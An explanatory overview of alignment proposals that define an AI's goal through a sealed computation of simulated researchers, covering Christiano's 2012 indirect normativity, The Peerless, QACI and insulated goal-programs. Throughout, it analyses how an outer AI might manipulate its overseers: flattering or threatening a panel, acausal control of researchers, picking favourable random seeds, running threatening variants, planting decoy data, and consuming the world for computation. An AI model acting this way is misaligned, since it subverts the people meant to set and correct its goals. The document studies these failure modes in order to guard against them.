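# Proposals to gain time for AI alignment by placing researchers inside a sealed computation

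## Why more research time is wanted, and what a sealed computation is

The alignment problem is how to get AI systems to pursue what people actually want, and to keep doing so once the systems are more capable than the people who built them. Some researchers doubt that they can solve it before such systems arrive, and a few have proposed gaining time by putting simulated researchers inside a computer program that nothing outside can influence. The simulated researchers would work there for as long as they need, and a powerful AI in the real world would then take their answer as its goal. Paul Christiano described an early and unusually exact version in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), though he said he did not think it was an adequate solution.

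Such a program is a *sealed computation*. Its starting data determine everything that happens in it, so nobody can steer it while it runs, and the outside world receives only its output. Several of the proposals use only a mathematical definition of the program, and nobody ever runs it.

### Why the calendar looks too short

The first difficulty is writing down a goal that is safe to pursue. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* states the standard worry that outside the laboratory there is "very little chance that we can specify our objectives completely and correctly", and that people may lose control of a capable machine that pursues the wrong ones. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, reached a similar view of human values from moral philosophy, psychology and neuroeconomics. In an exercise from a Stanford course on alignment, students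 are given a goal such as maximizing the total well-being of all sentient beings. One team refines the wording to protect its intention, and another looks for a way to satisfy it with a bad result. One such way would be to replace humanity with a vastly larger number of simple, contented creatures. Making the machine more intelligent does not remove the difficulty. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, argues that people would struggle to give sensible instructions to an AI far more intelligent than themselves, whether or not it wanted to follow them.

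Much of this is philosophy, which progresses slowly. The blog essay *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) points out that philosophers do not even agree on the method of ethics. Anyone who thinks that alignment depends on settling such questions first will expect to need decades or centuries.

AI companies work on a shorter timescale. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, worked inside the AI company Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its pace of March 2024 to October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up, again with much uncertainty, to the company's own use of AI. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR thought most useful,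 so outsiders must take much of this on trust. Two weeks later, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported from METR's tests of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. If a doubled pace lasts, it halves the time left before models reach any given level of ability.

According to influential forecasts, within about a year AIs will complete tasks that would take a human years. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that progress is slower, comparing those forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. From June to October, the length of task that AI could finish inside OpenAI with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than the forecasts imply. If Naam is right, alignment researchers have more time than the benchmark charts suggest,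 though they cannot tell from these data how much more.

Opinions on how much time is left vary so widely that *Counterfactual civilization simulation version 1.0*, a plan written for a research programme's 2024 intake, simply assumes "2-30 years" and asks what people could do with a lot more. Even thirty years, though comfortable for an engineering project, is short for work on ethics. Pausing or slowing AI development would give researchers more calendar time, whereas a sealed computation would make their work depend less on how much of it they have.

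### The common pattern

*The Peerless* describes the pattern in its simplest form. The first step is to scan human brains or extract them from simulations of Earth. The second is to build a safe virtual environment where these people have all the time they need to work out alignment or design a better environment for doing so. The third is to build an AI in the real world, called the *outer AI*, whose goal is to implement whatever goal that computation determines. Other proposals change the details, but each must specify who is inside, what seals the computation, how long it runs and how the outer AI uses the answer.

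The inhabitants are usually *brain emulations*, also called uploads, which are computer models of particular people's brains, detailed enough to think and act as those people would. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. Some proposals involve a single emulated person, and others a community or a whole civilization. Some more recent proposals instead use language models that imitate researchers.

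The seal depends more on logic than on physical security. If an AI's goal is to do whatever a nearby panel of researchers decides, it has a reason to flatter, deceive or threaten them into a decision that is easier to carry out. In a comment under *Thoughts on Iason Gabriel's Artificial Intelligence, Values*, Christiano describes a human embedded in the physical world as "a soft target for would-be attackers". A deterministic program with fixed starting data and no input does not have this weakness. Its output is as fixed as the thousandth digit of pi, so an AI can discover it but cannot change it. Breaking into the computer would not help either, because the goal refers to what the program would output if run correctly, and a tampered computer is running a different program.

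For this reason, *The Peerless* expects the outer AI to want an accurate run and to leave the inhabitants alone. Leake relies on the same property in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*. QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval) is a proposal that builds the AI's goal from one person's answers to hypothetical questions. Its program also ignores all input, so the AI has no way to hijack the true result.

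Determinism leaves one gap, which participants noticed in a 2012 discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Formalizing value extrapolation*. The people inside may try to predict the outer AI. If they let their answer depend on the prediction, the AI's behavior affects the answer even though no signal enters the program, and the AI could behave in whatever way leads them to choose a goal that is easy to satisfy. The participants called this acausal control. One of them described the remedy as a reverse of the usual AI box, since it must keep an AI out rather than in. The program should therefore take no input, deliver its output blindly and never run a copy of the outer AI. Only the inhabitants' discipline can guarantee that last condition, and another participant expected them to relax it deliberately once they understood enough theory to do so safely.

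*Subjective time* is time as the inhabitants experience it, as opposed to calendar time outside. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a biological brain would live through a century in about five weeks. The speed and cost of real machines limit how much subjective time is available if the program has to run on them, but an author can specify ten million years as easily as ten if the program exists only as a definition.

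The answer leaves through an *output channel*, an agreed place or format where the outside world looks for it. The form of the answer varies between proposals. It may be a complete goal, as in *The Peerless*, or a function that scores the outer AI's possible actions, as in QACI. Christiano's process, as participants in *Formalizing value extrapolation* understood it, outputs a single number that the AI tries to control.

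### What kind of goal this is

These proposals aim at a *formal goal*, which is written entirely as mathematics or code and doesn't rely on a person's later judgement. "Implement the goal that this program outputs" can be a formal goal, provided that the program and the way to read its output are fully specified. "Be kind" is not, because somebody has to interpret it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the underlying strategy its name, *indirect normativity*. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* entry defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* writes the idea as a utility function, a rule that gives every possible world a number:

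U(w) = the value I would assign to w at the end of an ideal process of reflection.

The formula is hardly more precise than "be kind", because it doesn't specify what the process consists of or who carries it out. A sealed computation is an attempt to specify both with a program.

Even a perfect formal goal would leave *inner alignment* unsolved, the problem of making a trained AI really pursue the goal its designers specified. Leake narrows the requirement to an AI that does its best to pick an answer to a mathematical problem, and hopes this is easier to achieve, but it is still demanding. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of the world they act on. Traditional models of rational action assume that an agent is cleanly separated from its world, and an outer AI in the real world would not be.

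### Defining a computation without running it

One sceptic in *Formalizing value extrapolation* compared the approach to fixing global warming by building a city on the moon devoted to the task. The objection is that people who can solve the problem inside a simulation might as well solve it outside one. Only someone with very little time but enormous computing power would have reason to use the simulation.

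The reply was that the plan doesn't need an enormous computer, because an AI can pursue whatever program X would output without running X. It only has to reason about what X would likely output.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* explains Christiano's proposal with a close parallel from mathematics. Let n be the number of primes below 2 raised to the power 2¹⁰⁰. This defines n exactly, although no computer will ever count that far. People still know a good deal about n. It is larger than a million, and the prime number theorem, which gives the approximate density of primes, implies that roughly one in every 9 × 10²⁹ numbers below the bound is prime.

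An AI whose goal is a sealed computation would be in a similar position. Leake illustrates this by asking whether a character in the dialogue is more likely to be thinking about his father or about the pope's uncle. Taken literally, as a question about a simulated universe, this requires computing all of history up to the room he is standing in, but his friends can make a good guess at once. Similarly, long before an AI could predict the simulated researchers' finished theory of value, it could be confident that they would condemn torture. It could start on weak hardware and improve its guesses as it grew.

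Proposals that give simulated researchers infinite computing power usually describe a mathematical object, so no one has to build a computer that powerful. *Counterfactual civilization simulation version 1.0* defines a simulation of up to two billion years of history on Earth and states that the AI is not expected to run it.

*Formalizing value extrapolation* raises two central objections. Reasoning about the program may be too inaccurate, and an AI seeking a better answer might then convert everything within reach into computers to run the program instead. The definition does not forbid this. Whether it happens depends on how much the AI values a rough guess compared with an exact result.

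The other objection is that two mathematically equivalent definitions can differ greatly in how useful they are as guidance for an AI. Christiano's definition uses brain-scan data to identify a particular human being. One could replace the data with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the original, and add an instruction to search through all possible data until something matches. If the hash is long enough, the new definition identifies the same person and yields the same output. But an AI that studied only the formula could no longer tell that it concerned a human being, and could not conclude that torture was bad.

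A defender of the plan answered that the AI can work out what the formula is about by watching the people who wrote it or asking them. This seems right for an AI with ample access to the world. It also means that in the early stages, while the AI can only guess, good behaviour would depend on its understanding of its makers, and the formula would do little more than determine which guesses are correct.

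### Finding the right people in the mathematics

A formal goal can refer to a person only by identifying them in a mathematical description of the world, and many descriptions will fit the same evidence. Several authors therefore use the *universal prior*, also called the Solomonoff prior. This is a probability distribution over all programs in which each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so a program of L bits has weight 2⁻ᴸ.

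Suppose that exactly two programs reproduce everything observed so far, one 10 bits long and the other 13. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, a ratio of eight to one. If the shorter program predicts that the next observation will be a 1 and the longer predicts a 0, the probability of a 1 is 8/9, or about 89%. The same rule applies to realistic programs, which are far longer. No computer can work out the full distribution exactly, because that would require determining what every possible program does, including those that never stop, so the proposal again relies on a definition that cannot be run.

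Short programs do not always describe what someone meant to specify. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, warned that if the universe has a brief description, the best specification of a person's behaviour may be essentially that description, so nobody would learn anything about the person alone. Some researchers go further and argue that the prior is malign, because programs that carry much of its weight could contain agents who shape the predictions for their own ends.

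### Six versions of the idea

*Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (Jacob Cannell, 2022) describes a "simbox", in which people outside a simulation watch AIs that do not know they are in it, to test whether the AIs behave altruistically. In a sealed computation, the people are inside and the AI outside takes its goal from them.

Sealed computations themselves differ most in whom they put inside and in whether anybody has to run them.

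| Version | Who is inside | Time available | Use of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's 2012 definition | One emulated person, who can create companions | Unlimited, by definition | The outer AI tries to control a number that the process outputs |
| *The Peerless* and the insulated goal-program | Emulated people or simulated researchers | As long as they need | The outer AI implements their goal, or runs their program as its goal |
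| QACI | One person answering hypothetical questions | A short interval, repeated many times by definition | A function scores the outer AI's possible actions |
| Simulated civilization | A founding group and its descendants | Up to billions of years, by definition | A plan or a formal goal, read from an agreed place |
| Emulated researchers on real computers | Brain emulations | As much as the hardware allows | People outside apply the research |
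| Language models as stand-ins | Models that imitate researchers | As much as the computing budget allows | People or an outer AI use the research |

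## Christiano's 2012 proposal: a goal defined by a person with unlimited computing

Christiano wrote most of his proposal while visiting the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. He thought that people facing a possible catastrophe should concentrate on surviving it, even though it might be better to understand values before trying to define them. He wanted them to leave as much of the philosophy as they could to a hypothetical person with an arbitrarily powerful computer and no time limit. The AI's goal is whatever this person eventually settles on.

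### From a recorded person to a number

The definition has to start by identifying a particular human being in purely mathematical terms. One method is to put a person in a box, record everything that reaches them and everything they do in response, and define the person as the simplest model consistent with the record. If the record consists of inputs x₁, …, xₙ and responses y₁, …, yₙ, the person is

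P = the shortest program that, given x₁, …, xᵢ, returns yᵢ for every i from 1 to n.

Nobody has to find P, since the definition only requires that it exist. But P must also respond as the person would to inputs that are not in the record. Christiano argues in *What is paul-boxing?* that a person is easier to specify because a slightly wrong copy of a mind may not work as a mind at all. A slightly wrong model therefore soon makes bad predictions, and observations of people quickly rule it out. He compares this with a computer, which would stop working if someone flipped its bits at random but is no harder to predict for that reason when left intact.

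This covers errors that show up in ordinary behaviour, but a model could match years of recorded life and still go wrong in its first century with an unlimited computer, and nothing in the record would reveal the problem in advance. Christiano warned in 2011 that the shortest description of a person may really describe the whole universe, and this also applies to P. He later said that other methods had mostly replaced the box, which had never really been necessary. Any exact way of picking out a person, such as brain-scan data, would do.

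Christiano thought the other half of the proposal, which he calls explicit extrapolation, was probably more important. It finds out what someone would want under better conditions by defining those conditions and seeing what the person does in them. P is therefore placed in a hypothetical environment, which the author must describe exactly enough to make it part of the program. The environment contains the computer and a terminal for the final answer. P can use the computer to create companions, including copies of themselves, and participants in the 2012 LessWrong discussion expected the group to then build enhanced people and safe AIs as helpers. The group deliberates until, in Christiano's later description, its reflection has adequately converged, meaning that more reflection would hardly change the result.

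The process then returns a single number, U. This is an odd form for a goal, because a utility function normally takes a possible world and returns its value, whereas U takes nothing. It can still depend on what the AI does. The hypothetical people can finish by writing a program that describes the real world, including the AI, and scores how well things go there. The AI chooses the action that gives U the highest expected value:

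a* = the action a that maximizes E[U | the AI does a].

With a bare number, the author doesn't have to decide in advance whether a goal should apply to worlds, histories or experiences. In later exchanges Christiano usually imagined the person returning a function that scores each possible action from 0 to 1, which also leaves this open. According to Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, maximizing the expected value of outcomes, E[U(w)], might be a very useful principle for organizing a system, and it is not clear that maximizing a score for actions, E[U′(a)], is a satisfactory substitute.

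### Why "not terrible" falls short of adequate

Christiano claimed that this was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal to meet what he called the "not terrible" bar, meaning that an AI could pursue it without caveats or restrictions and the consequences would not obviously be terrible. Goals that people write down directly tend to fail this test. Under Christiano's definition, a disastrous interpretation would have to survive centuries of scrutiny by a person who could reject it. But a goal that meets this bar can still fall well short of safe, and he told LessWrong readers that they wouldn't want to run an AI with these values.

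*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that Christiano formalized the wrong thing. It describes his proposal as a way to safely outsource the extrapolation of values to a group of uploads, who must do all the hard work. It recommends extrapolating values directly, by identifying the decision procedure behind human choices, idealizing it by its own criteria, and giving an AI the resulting utility function. Identifying the procedure is a problem in cognitive neuroscience, and idealizing it is a conceptual problem in decision theory.

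Christiano later replied to another researcher who also hoped to infer values directly from behaviour. He asked how the method would deal with a committee that has not yet reached an efficient compromise. The committee's past decisions do not reveal the compromise, and he saw no way to infer it except by working out how the members would continue to deliberate. He thinks individuals similarly have conflicting preferences that change as they reflect. If he is right, the direct method would also require simulating deliberation.

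Even if simulated people do the work, the designers still have to make ethical decisions, which they may mistake for engineering decisions. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives the example of whether to leave hunger out of the model, since hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly. But the capacity to suffer, including from hunger, seems to be part of the empathy that people's ethics rests on. The designers must also choose whose brain to use and how long to run it. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that a village fool would presumably fail, and asked how anyone could be sure that a reasonably intelligent person would succeed.

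Christiano proposes letting the deliberation run until it converges. According to the essay, the model's moral views may stabilize, but this probably depends on other choices, such as whether the environment includes periodic stressful events. The essay also warns that the deliberation might settle on a goal U′ that only approximates the right goal U. An AI that optimizes strongly for U′ could then produce a world very different from the one that is best according to U. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stands for once people optimize for it.

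A partial defence is that the simulated person doesn't have to write down a complete theory of value. In *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano advises using a model of a mind only to reach an indirect instruction, such as doing whatever people want and asking them when the time comes, and not to specify values themselves. Small errors in the model would then matter less, since many slightly different people would arrive at the same instruction. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant similarly suggested that U might only give the AI a reason to rebuild itself as a different and safer AI, without expressing human values at all.

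*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that the proposal assumes consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. Another commentator liked the proposal because it assumed less than a rival design about what morality is. The format favours consequentialism, since the AI has to maximize something, but the people inside may reject that theory and write a U that rewards the AI for obeying rules or deferring to someone else.

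### Whether the AI can influence a process that ignores it

The most serious objection in the LessWrong discussion was acausal control, the possibility that the AI could influence people who merely predict it. A participant raised this objection after Christiano remarked that the process just outputs a number for the AI to control. On further thought, the participant considered it a strong argument against indirect normativity, whatever kind of object the person in the proposal returned.

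Suppose the person is choosing between a demanding goal and an easy one, and uses the unlimited computer to predict what the outer AI would do with each. The AI can work out that the person will make this prediction, so it adopts a policy of working well for the easy goal and badly for the demanding one. The person foresees this and settles for the easy goal.

The participant who proposed the reverse AI box saw no additional problem, because the people inside shouldn't run any other unsafe AI either. Christiano agreed only in part, answering that once the people inside are powerful enough, they do let the AI in, "because this is how you control it". This is because U would be a constant if nothing in its definition depended on the AI's behaviour, and the AI would then have no reason to prefer one action to another. The hypothetical people must eventually write something that refers to the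 AI, either explicitly or by describing a world that contains it.

The defender of the reverse box then argued that the outer AI is meant to control the value of U, since that is what pursuing the goal involves, but must not control the researchers who decide how U depends on its behaviour. The participant who had raised the objection doubted that this distinction was fundamental, and suspected that Christiano saw it only as a safety rule, which the researchers could relax in time. The defender accepted the point.

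Ignoring the AI helps, but the researchers can hardly tell whether a goal is workable without considering what an AI would do with it. They would eventually need a theory of how to reason safely about an agent that is reasoning about them. Nobody in the discussion had such a theory, and the plan relies on the researchers to find one before they need it.

A later LessWrong thread, *An argument against indirect normativity*, discusses a related weakness involving "basilisks", the forum's name for hypothetical agents whose threats can affect only people who think about them. The participants avoided spelling out the argument. One of them agreed that the approach had this weakness, and thought that anyone who understood both basilisks and Christiano's idea could reconstruct the argument in about five minutes. A person with an unlimited computer and centuries to think would be unusually exposed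 to such threats.

### Acting on a guess about the answer

Even if the people inside choose well, the AI has to find out what they chose. In a later exchange with Christiano, the researcher who favoured inferring values from behaviour objected that predicting such a long deliberation exactly might be computationally infeasible. The AI would then have to rely on an approximation, but it is hard to specify what makes an approximation valid without solving the problem of specifying goals in some other way. For example, two forecasts might agree about nearly everything the hypothetical people think and differ only on whether they would approve of a certain use of force. Which forecast counts as closer depends on what matters, which the deliberation was supposed to determine.

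Christiano also assumed that exact prediction was infeasible. He replied that the AI's task is to choose the action with the highest expected U, given its uncertainty about U, rather than to predict the process. Suppose it thinks the hypothetical people are equally likely to favour plan A or plan B. Carrying out either plan scores 1 if they favour it and 0 if they don't, so each has an expected score of 0.5. If protecting people and keeping both plans available scores 0.8 in either case, the AI should do that. Christiano thought this approach captured the right notion of approximate prediction.

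The rule removes the need for a separate measure of closeness, but the result depends on how good the AI's probabilities are. An AI that was certain of plan A for bad reasons would still follow the rule and carry out plan A.

In another exchange, the same critic doubted that designers could build an AI with good probabilities about such a process. To the AI, the simulation is an arbitrary program that returns a string of bits and takes far too much computation to run. The critic was developing a theory of optimal predictors, whose estimates are as good as any efficient algorithm can produce. Every function has an optimal predictor, but the predictor generally needs advice that takes as much computation to produce as the function itself. Some classes of problem have enough structure to make the advice unnecessary, but the critic saw no such structure in Christiano's simulation. The obstacle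 therefore arises while the designers are building the AI, before it has any computing power of its own.

Christiano agreed that no known technique could implement a goal as abstract as this. As evidence that it is possible, he cited people, who can be motivated by abstractly defined goals and still survive and gather resources effectively. The critic thought people can do this only for very special goals. Human intuition about mathematical statements comes from experience with proofs, so it is reliable only where a short proof or refutation exists. Nobody should expect a short proof about the outcome of centuries of thought.

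Christiano conceded that the AI almost certainly couldn't have an optimal predictor. But he thought a person could still try their best to maximize the output of a process of reflection far too complex to simulate, and he considered such an effort good enough for alignment. The AI's performance had to approach the optimum only on nearer tasks, such as gathering resources.

The comparison with a person partly supports Christiano, because a person told to serve the conclusions of such a process would know that it involved human beings and would draw on a lifetime's knowledge of them. But Christiano already had doubts in 2012 about whether an AI would recognize what the definition was about. Current training methods make this harder, because developers normally train a system by scoring its attempts, and nobody can compute U to score even one. Christiano accepted that a symbolic description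 of preferences was unsuitable for training.

### What the 2021 version changed

Christiano returned to indirect normativity in the 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which deals mainly with how to get an AI to answer questions truthfully about things that it knows but its overseers cannot check. One section uses such answers to define a utility function. When a reader asked what was wrong with the 2012 version, Christiano said that it had aimed to be precise, by providing code that would output the utility value if run for a very long time. His basic concern, which the reader had raised in 2012, was that an AI capable of acquiring power might still be unable to reason about so abstract a definition. A lesser worry was that the definition relied on hypothetical people very unlike any who exist, who might therefore reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones.

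The new version replaces the person in a mathematical environment with people in possible futures of the real world, where their AI is protecting them. Someone today can delegate judgement of the distant future to a person living somewhat later in one of these futures, who can delegate it again, and so on to a final person, whom the exchange calls H_limit. To apply the definition, the AI must make easy predictions about human beings, which it is good at, and predictions about the future that any power-seeking AI should be able to make. An AI that cannot make these predictions about the future would presumably also be too weak to take over. The people in the chain may still consult a digital process that predicts hypothetical humans, so a sealed computation remains an option but is no longer the foundation of the goal.

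The change also suits the report's main subject. Realistic methods of eliciting an AI's knowledge seem unlikely to extract mathematical facts far too complex for humans to derive, and the output of the 2012 process is such a fact. Christiano wanted the goal to depend only on answers that these methods could provide, mostly to clarify what those answers would have to be and whether fairly narrow methods might be enough.

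The reader was not convinced that power-seeking would give an AI the right abilities. To gain power, an AI needs good predictions about likely futures, but the chain might end with someone in a very unlikely and unfamiliar future. Christiano replied that he wanted to delegate only to people very similar to those who will actually exist, and ideally indistinguishable from them. Very alien people frightened him, partly because they might behave strangely and the AI would have trouble reasoning about them. Even with familiar people, the AI would reason abstractly and could not predict any particular statement in detail.

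Another difficulty is how to get useful advice from H_limit, who is busy with their own life. If H_limit were copied into a virtual environment, told about the present situation and asked what to do, the copy would know that it was not living in the real world, which Christiano had hoped to avoid. He proposed instead that each person in the chain say only what they want their own future to look like. By the time anyone asks, though, the AI may already have failed to gather the resources it needs to provide that future. The definition therefore has the AI compare possible courses from the start. If people on one course would end up with an AI that couldn't give them what they wanted, the AI backs up and takes another, and the people on the rejected course don't know that this is about to happen.

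Christiano did not think the strong form of this could work. Some of the people may grow wiser and realize that something in their past was bad. If they report it, the AI will choose a different course and they will never exist, so they have a selfish reason to claim they are satisfied. More generally, people may look for signs that a possible future is their own and prefer it for that reason. The AI would then get approval even if it had prepared badly, and would lose its incentive to acquire the resources it needs to protect anyone. Christiano saw no way to restore the incentive without giving up the separation that removes the AI's reason to manipulate people. He thought many other ways of defining values had a worse form of the same problem, and that those that seemed to avoid it did so only by being very vague about what "values" means.

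## The Peerless and the insulated goal-program

In 2022 Tamsin Leake, who also publishes as carado, proposed *The Peerless*, a plan in which real minds would live in a virtual environment that an AI has reason to run. It is closer to an engineering project than Christiano's definition, whose contents nobody has to build. Leake acknowledged complications in every part of the plan, but thought it a reasonable one to start working on, given the state of alignment research.

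The name *Peerless* almost certainly comes from a spacecraft in Greg Egan's *Orthogonal* trilogy. The trilogy describes a world threatened by the Hurtlers, meteors of unprecedented speed, whose inhabitants lack the science to deal with them. In that universe, many generations can pass on a fast enough ship while only a few years go by at home, so the inhabitants send one out to do the research. A Strange Horizons review of the second volume describes the ship as an entire mountain, named the *Peerless*. According to the magazine's review of the third, the ship turns round after six generations, and the descendants of its crew return four years into the home world's future. The connection with Leake's plan is an inference from the names, but the research organisation whose strategy she set out as carado (2023), in *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change*, shares its name with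 the trilogy.

The travellers need a reason to keep working for a place they have never seen. A character in Egan's *The Arrows of Time* expects that they will, because their own descendants depend on the result. Leake's researchers would have a similar reason, since the outer AI controls the machines they run on. Unlike Egan's travellers, they never come home to explain what they found or correct a misunderstanding, so the AI has to act on the answer they leave.

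### Minds, an environment and a goal

Nobody can yet scan a brain in enough detail for the plan's first step. Leake's alternative is to copy people from a simulated Earth. She says such a simulation might be found in the universal distribution, the collection of all programs weighted by the universal prior. If the laws of physics can be written as a short program, a search that tries programs in order of length will eventually reach that program.

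The search must then locate the researchers within the simulated universe. This adds only about 80 bits to the description, enough to pick out one place among a trillion trillion. Running the program is the hard part, because no existing computer could come close to simulating a planet's history in such detail. The search also needs a way to tell which planet is Earth, and Leake later suggested that a large copy of the internet could help to identify the right world or even to reconstruct particular people. This route avoids the brain scanner but requires an enormous computation, which would also recreate every bad life in Earth's history.

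The second step, building the environment, is easier because the inhabitants may later replace it with a better one. The first version only has to keep a group of competent people sane and cooperative until they can improve it, so its designers don't have to plan a society that will last for thousands of years.

Leake later used the same idea to answer the worry that power corrupts idealists. People reflecting inside a computation can use it to design better ways of reflecting, which are more likely to preserve or recover their original values. She accepts that many people would fail at this, but thinks the designers need only one person or group that would do well enough. A small group can serve everyone if its members want everyone's values to count. In her view, this reduces much of the problem to finding someone who is smart, reasonable and likely to keep their values, which seems far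 easier than writing down a goal directly. However, it requires predicting a person's character under conditions nobody has ever experienced.

The environment also has to protect the inhabitants from what they build. A commenter on Leake's later generalization of the plan warned that the inhabitants might create an unaligned AI that would destroy the virtual world. The danger is greatest with alignment researchers, the people the plan most needs, because they will want to use their plentiful computing power to test ideas on AI systems. Rules against dangerous programs would make the environment safer but could slow the research. The commenter thought the problem was solvable, assuming that people can build such an environment at all.

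The third step gives an AI the goal "implement whatever goal is determined by this deterministic computation". Another commenter on the generalization pointed out that nobody knows what kind of mathematical object a goal is, so the researchers inside and the AI outside have no agreed format for communicating one. The AI would need to know whether to expect a score for every possible world, a list of prohibitions or a program to run. Leake has since argued that informal definitions let a superintelligent AI choose whichever values make its job easiest. By that standard, the English sentence is a placeholder for a formal goal that someone still has to write, and whether any AI can be given such a goal is a separate problem.

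### A program as the final goal

Leake generalized the plan while taking part in Refine, a programme for people developing new approaches to alignment. An *insulated goal-program* is a program that an AI has the final goal of running. This splits the work into building a very intelligent AI with that goal and writing a program that produces something valuable when it runs. The second task becomes easier because the AI has no reason to alter the program. Whoever writes it can design a society or a research institute without having to defend it against a hostile superintelligence. In 2023 carado still divided the work in much the same way, into building a formal goal that would lead to good worlds and designing an AI that takes such a goal and pursues it.

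In *The Peerless*, the AI runs the computation to find out what to do, and then does it in the outside world. An AI with an insulated goal-program, by contrast, has finished its task once the program is running. Researchers inside the program may still look for a better goal, but they could then build the resulting world there too, without sending out an answer.

Leake listed components that people might use to build a goal-program. Brain emulations, which she calls "ems", could work on alignment or judge how well a situation satisfies human values. "Elves", her term for neural networks and other software that roughly represent human values or skills, could replace them if brain scanning is unavailable or if running emulations would carry a greater risk of large-scale suffering. Both would need shared workspaces, which might be programming tools or complete three-dimensional worlds. Other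 software would support people living together permanently, and she had already designed some of it for a video game she later abandoned.

Her remaining components are a program search, which searches possible programs for models or worlds that meet some criterion, and an observer program, which lets an emulation or a network inspect and perhaps edit what the search finds. A simulated Earth could supply researchers without requiring brain scans. It could also provide an alternative history in which someone influences AI researchers early on.

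Leake sketched a few combinations. The simplest is *The Peerless*. In another, networks representing human values forever inspect regions of simulated worlds, keeping those that seem good and discarding the rest. She thought this design quite vulnerable, because a program search can find hostile agents. In a third, the networks use a copy of the internet to reconstruct human minds, which then work on alignment. Any of these could have another layer of emulations or networks above it that can stop the process or change the plan.

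Leake saw a practical advantage in this modularity. Nobody can safely rehearse the release of a superintelligence, but engineers can test and improve many parts of a goal-program separately. They could check whether a shared workspace functions, or how often a network's judgements agree with those of the people it represents. They would learn much less from such tests about how the parts behave together over a thousand subjective years. A forum commenter who respected Leake's brainstorming doubted that clever schemes help much at this stage. The commenter thought the hard part is learning how to make sure that a plan has no flaws, and that once people can build robust systems, it will be clearer whether simulating researchers is a good use for them.

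### What determinism protects

Determinism matters because the AI could otherwise choose which history the program produces. Suppose the researchers' environment takes 40 random bits from the computer's hardware, which the AI controls. The program then has 2⁴⁰ possible histories, about 1.1 trillion, and each is a legitimate run. If the researchers endorse some trivially easy goal in one history out of every million, the AI has about a million such histories to choose from. It could look for one of them, supply the matching bits and truthfully report that it ran the program as written.

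Fixing the bits in advance leaves only one history, so the AI has nothing to choose from and, as *The Peerless* expects, no motive to interfere. The argument is sound given its assumptions that the AI needs a full run, that it gains nothing from also running other programs, and that the starting data are right.

An AI that only wants to know the researchers' answer can predict it from a simplified model of the computation, just as a pollster predicts an election without asking every voter. But the prediction might be wrong if the model leaves out a conversation that would change the researchers' minds.

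Christiano's rule of choosing the action with the highest expected score would take such errors into account if the AI's probabilities were good. Leake, explaining a later design, warns against a shortcut in which the AI picks the most likely version of the people it consults and does what that version would want. Suppose the most likely forecast of the researchers' answer has a probability of 40% and gives plan X a score of 1 and plan Y a score of 0.8. The other forecasts have a combined probability of 60% and give X a score of 0 and Y a score of 0.9. An AI that acts only on the most likely forecast carries out X, although X has an expected score of 0.4 and Y has one of 0.86.

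An AI with an insulated goal-program has to run the program, so predicting what it would do is not enough. The difficulty is defining what it means to run a program. Compilers, which prepare programs for a computer to run, routinely remove any step that doesn't affect the output. If the program consists of people living good lives and never outputs anything, that rule would remove all the people. The goal must therefore require the intermediate steps as well as the result. A commenter thought infra-Bayesian physicalism, a mathematical theory of agents, already offered a rough solution, because it allows an agent's losses to depend directly on which programs are running.

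A fixed program also doesn't stop the AI from running altered copies of it. Leake argued that the AI would have no reason to run long stretches of such variants, since they would use computing power and gain it nothing. That seems right for an AI that simply wants to execute the program. But for an AI trying to predict an answer with little computation, running shortened and altered versions is a natural way to test its predictions. The people in those versions might be as conscious as those in the real run, and the goal does not protect them.

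Variants could also bring back the problem of acausal control that participants in the 2012 discussion had raised. The researchers in the true run can't tell that they are in it. If they expected the AI to run a thousand altered copies in which anyone who chooses a demanding goal suffers for it, they might choose an easy goal in case they were in one of those copies. The AI would then have changed the answer without touching the program. This works only if the researchers predict the AI's policy and give in to it, so they could defeat it by firmly ignoring such threats. Still, the possibility might give the AI a reason to run variants.

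Mistakes in the starting data are a more ordinary problem. If an error in a brain scan leaves the simulated person with slightly less empathy, a deterministic program will preserve that error through centuries of deliberation. The designers cannot correct it once the AI has adopted the goal, because a goal that accepted later corrections would let the AI try to influence those corrections.

A goal that refers to data somewhere in the world, instead of containing them in full, can fail in further ways. *QACI*, a post about identifying pieces of data in a mathematical description of the universe, distinguishes two. The goal's description of the data may pick out the wrong thing by accident and produce garbage. Or some agent, perhaps the AI itself or distant aliens, may fill its part of the universe with decoys that fit that description better than the original does. The proposed defence is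 to locate the first instance of the AI and accept only data from before that point.

The same defence matters for a feature Leake wanted to add to the goal-program. Ideally, the program would receive the state of the world as it was before the AI changed anything, which would make much more information available inside. But that cutoff needs an exact definition. If it comes even slightly too late, the AI can arrange the world to suit itself before the program records it.

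### Losing the physical world

An AI that will do anything to run a program can use all the matter it can reach. Leake expects it to turn everything, including Earth, into *computronium*, a hypothetical material arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. She wants people, or at least their values, to survive inside the program, and she is willing to give up the physical world in exchange for deciding what runs on the computers that replace it.

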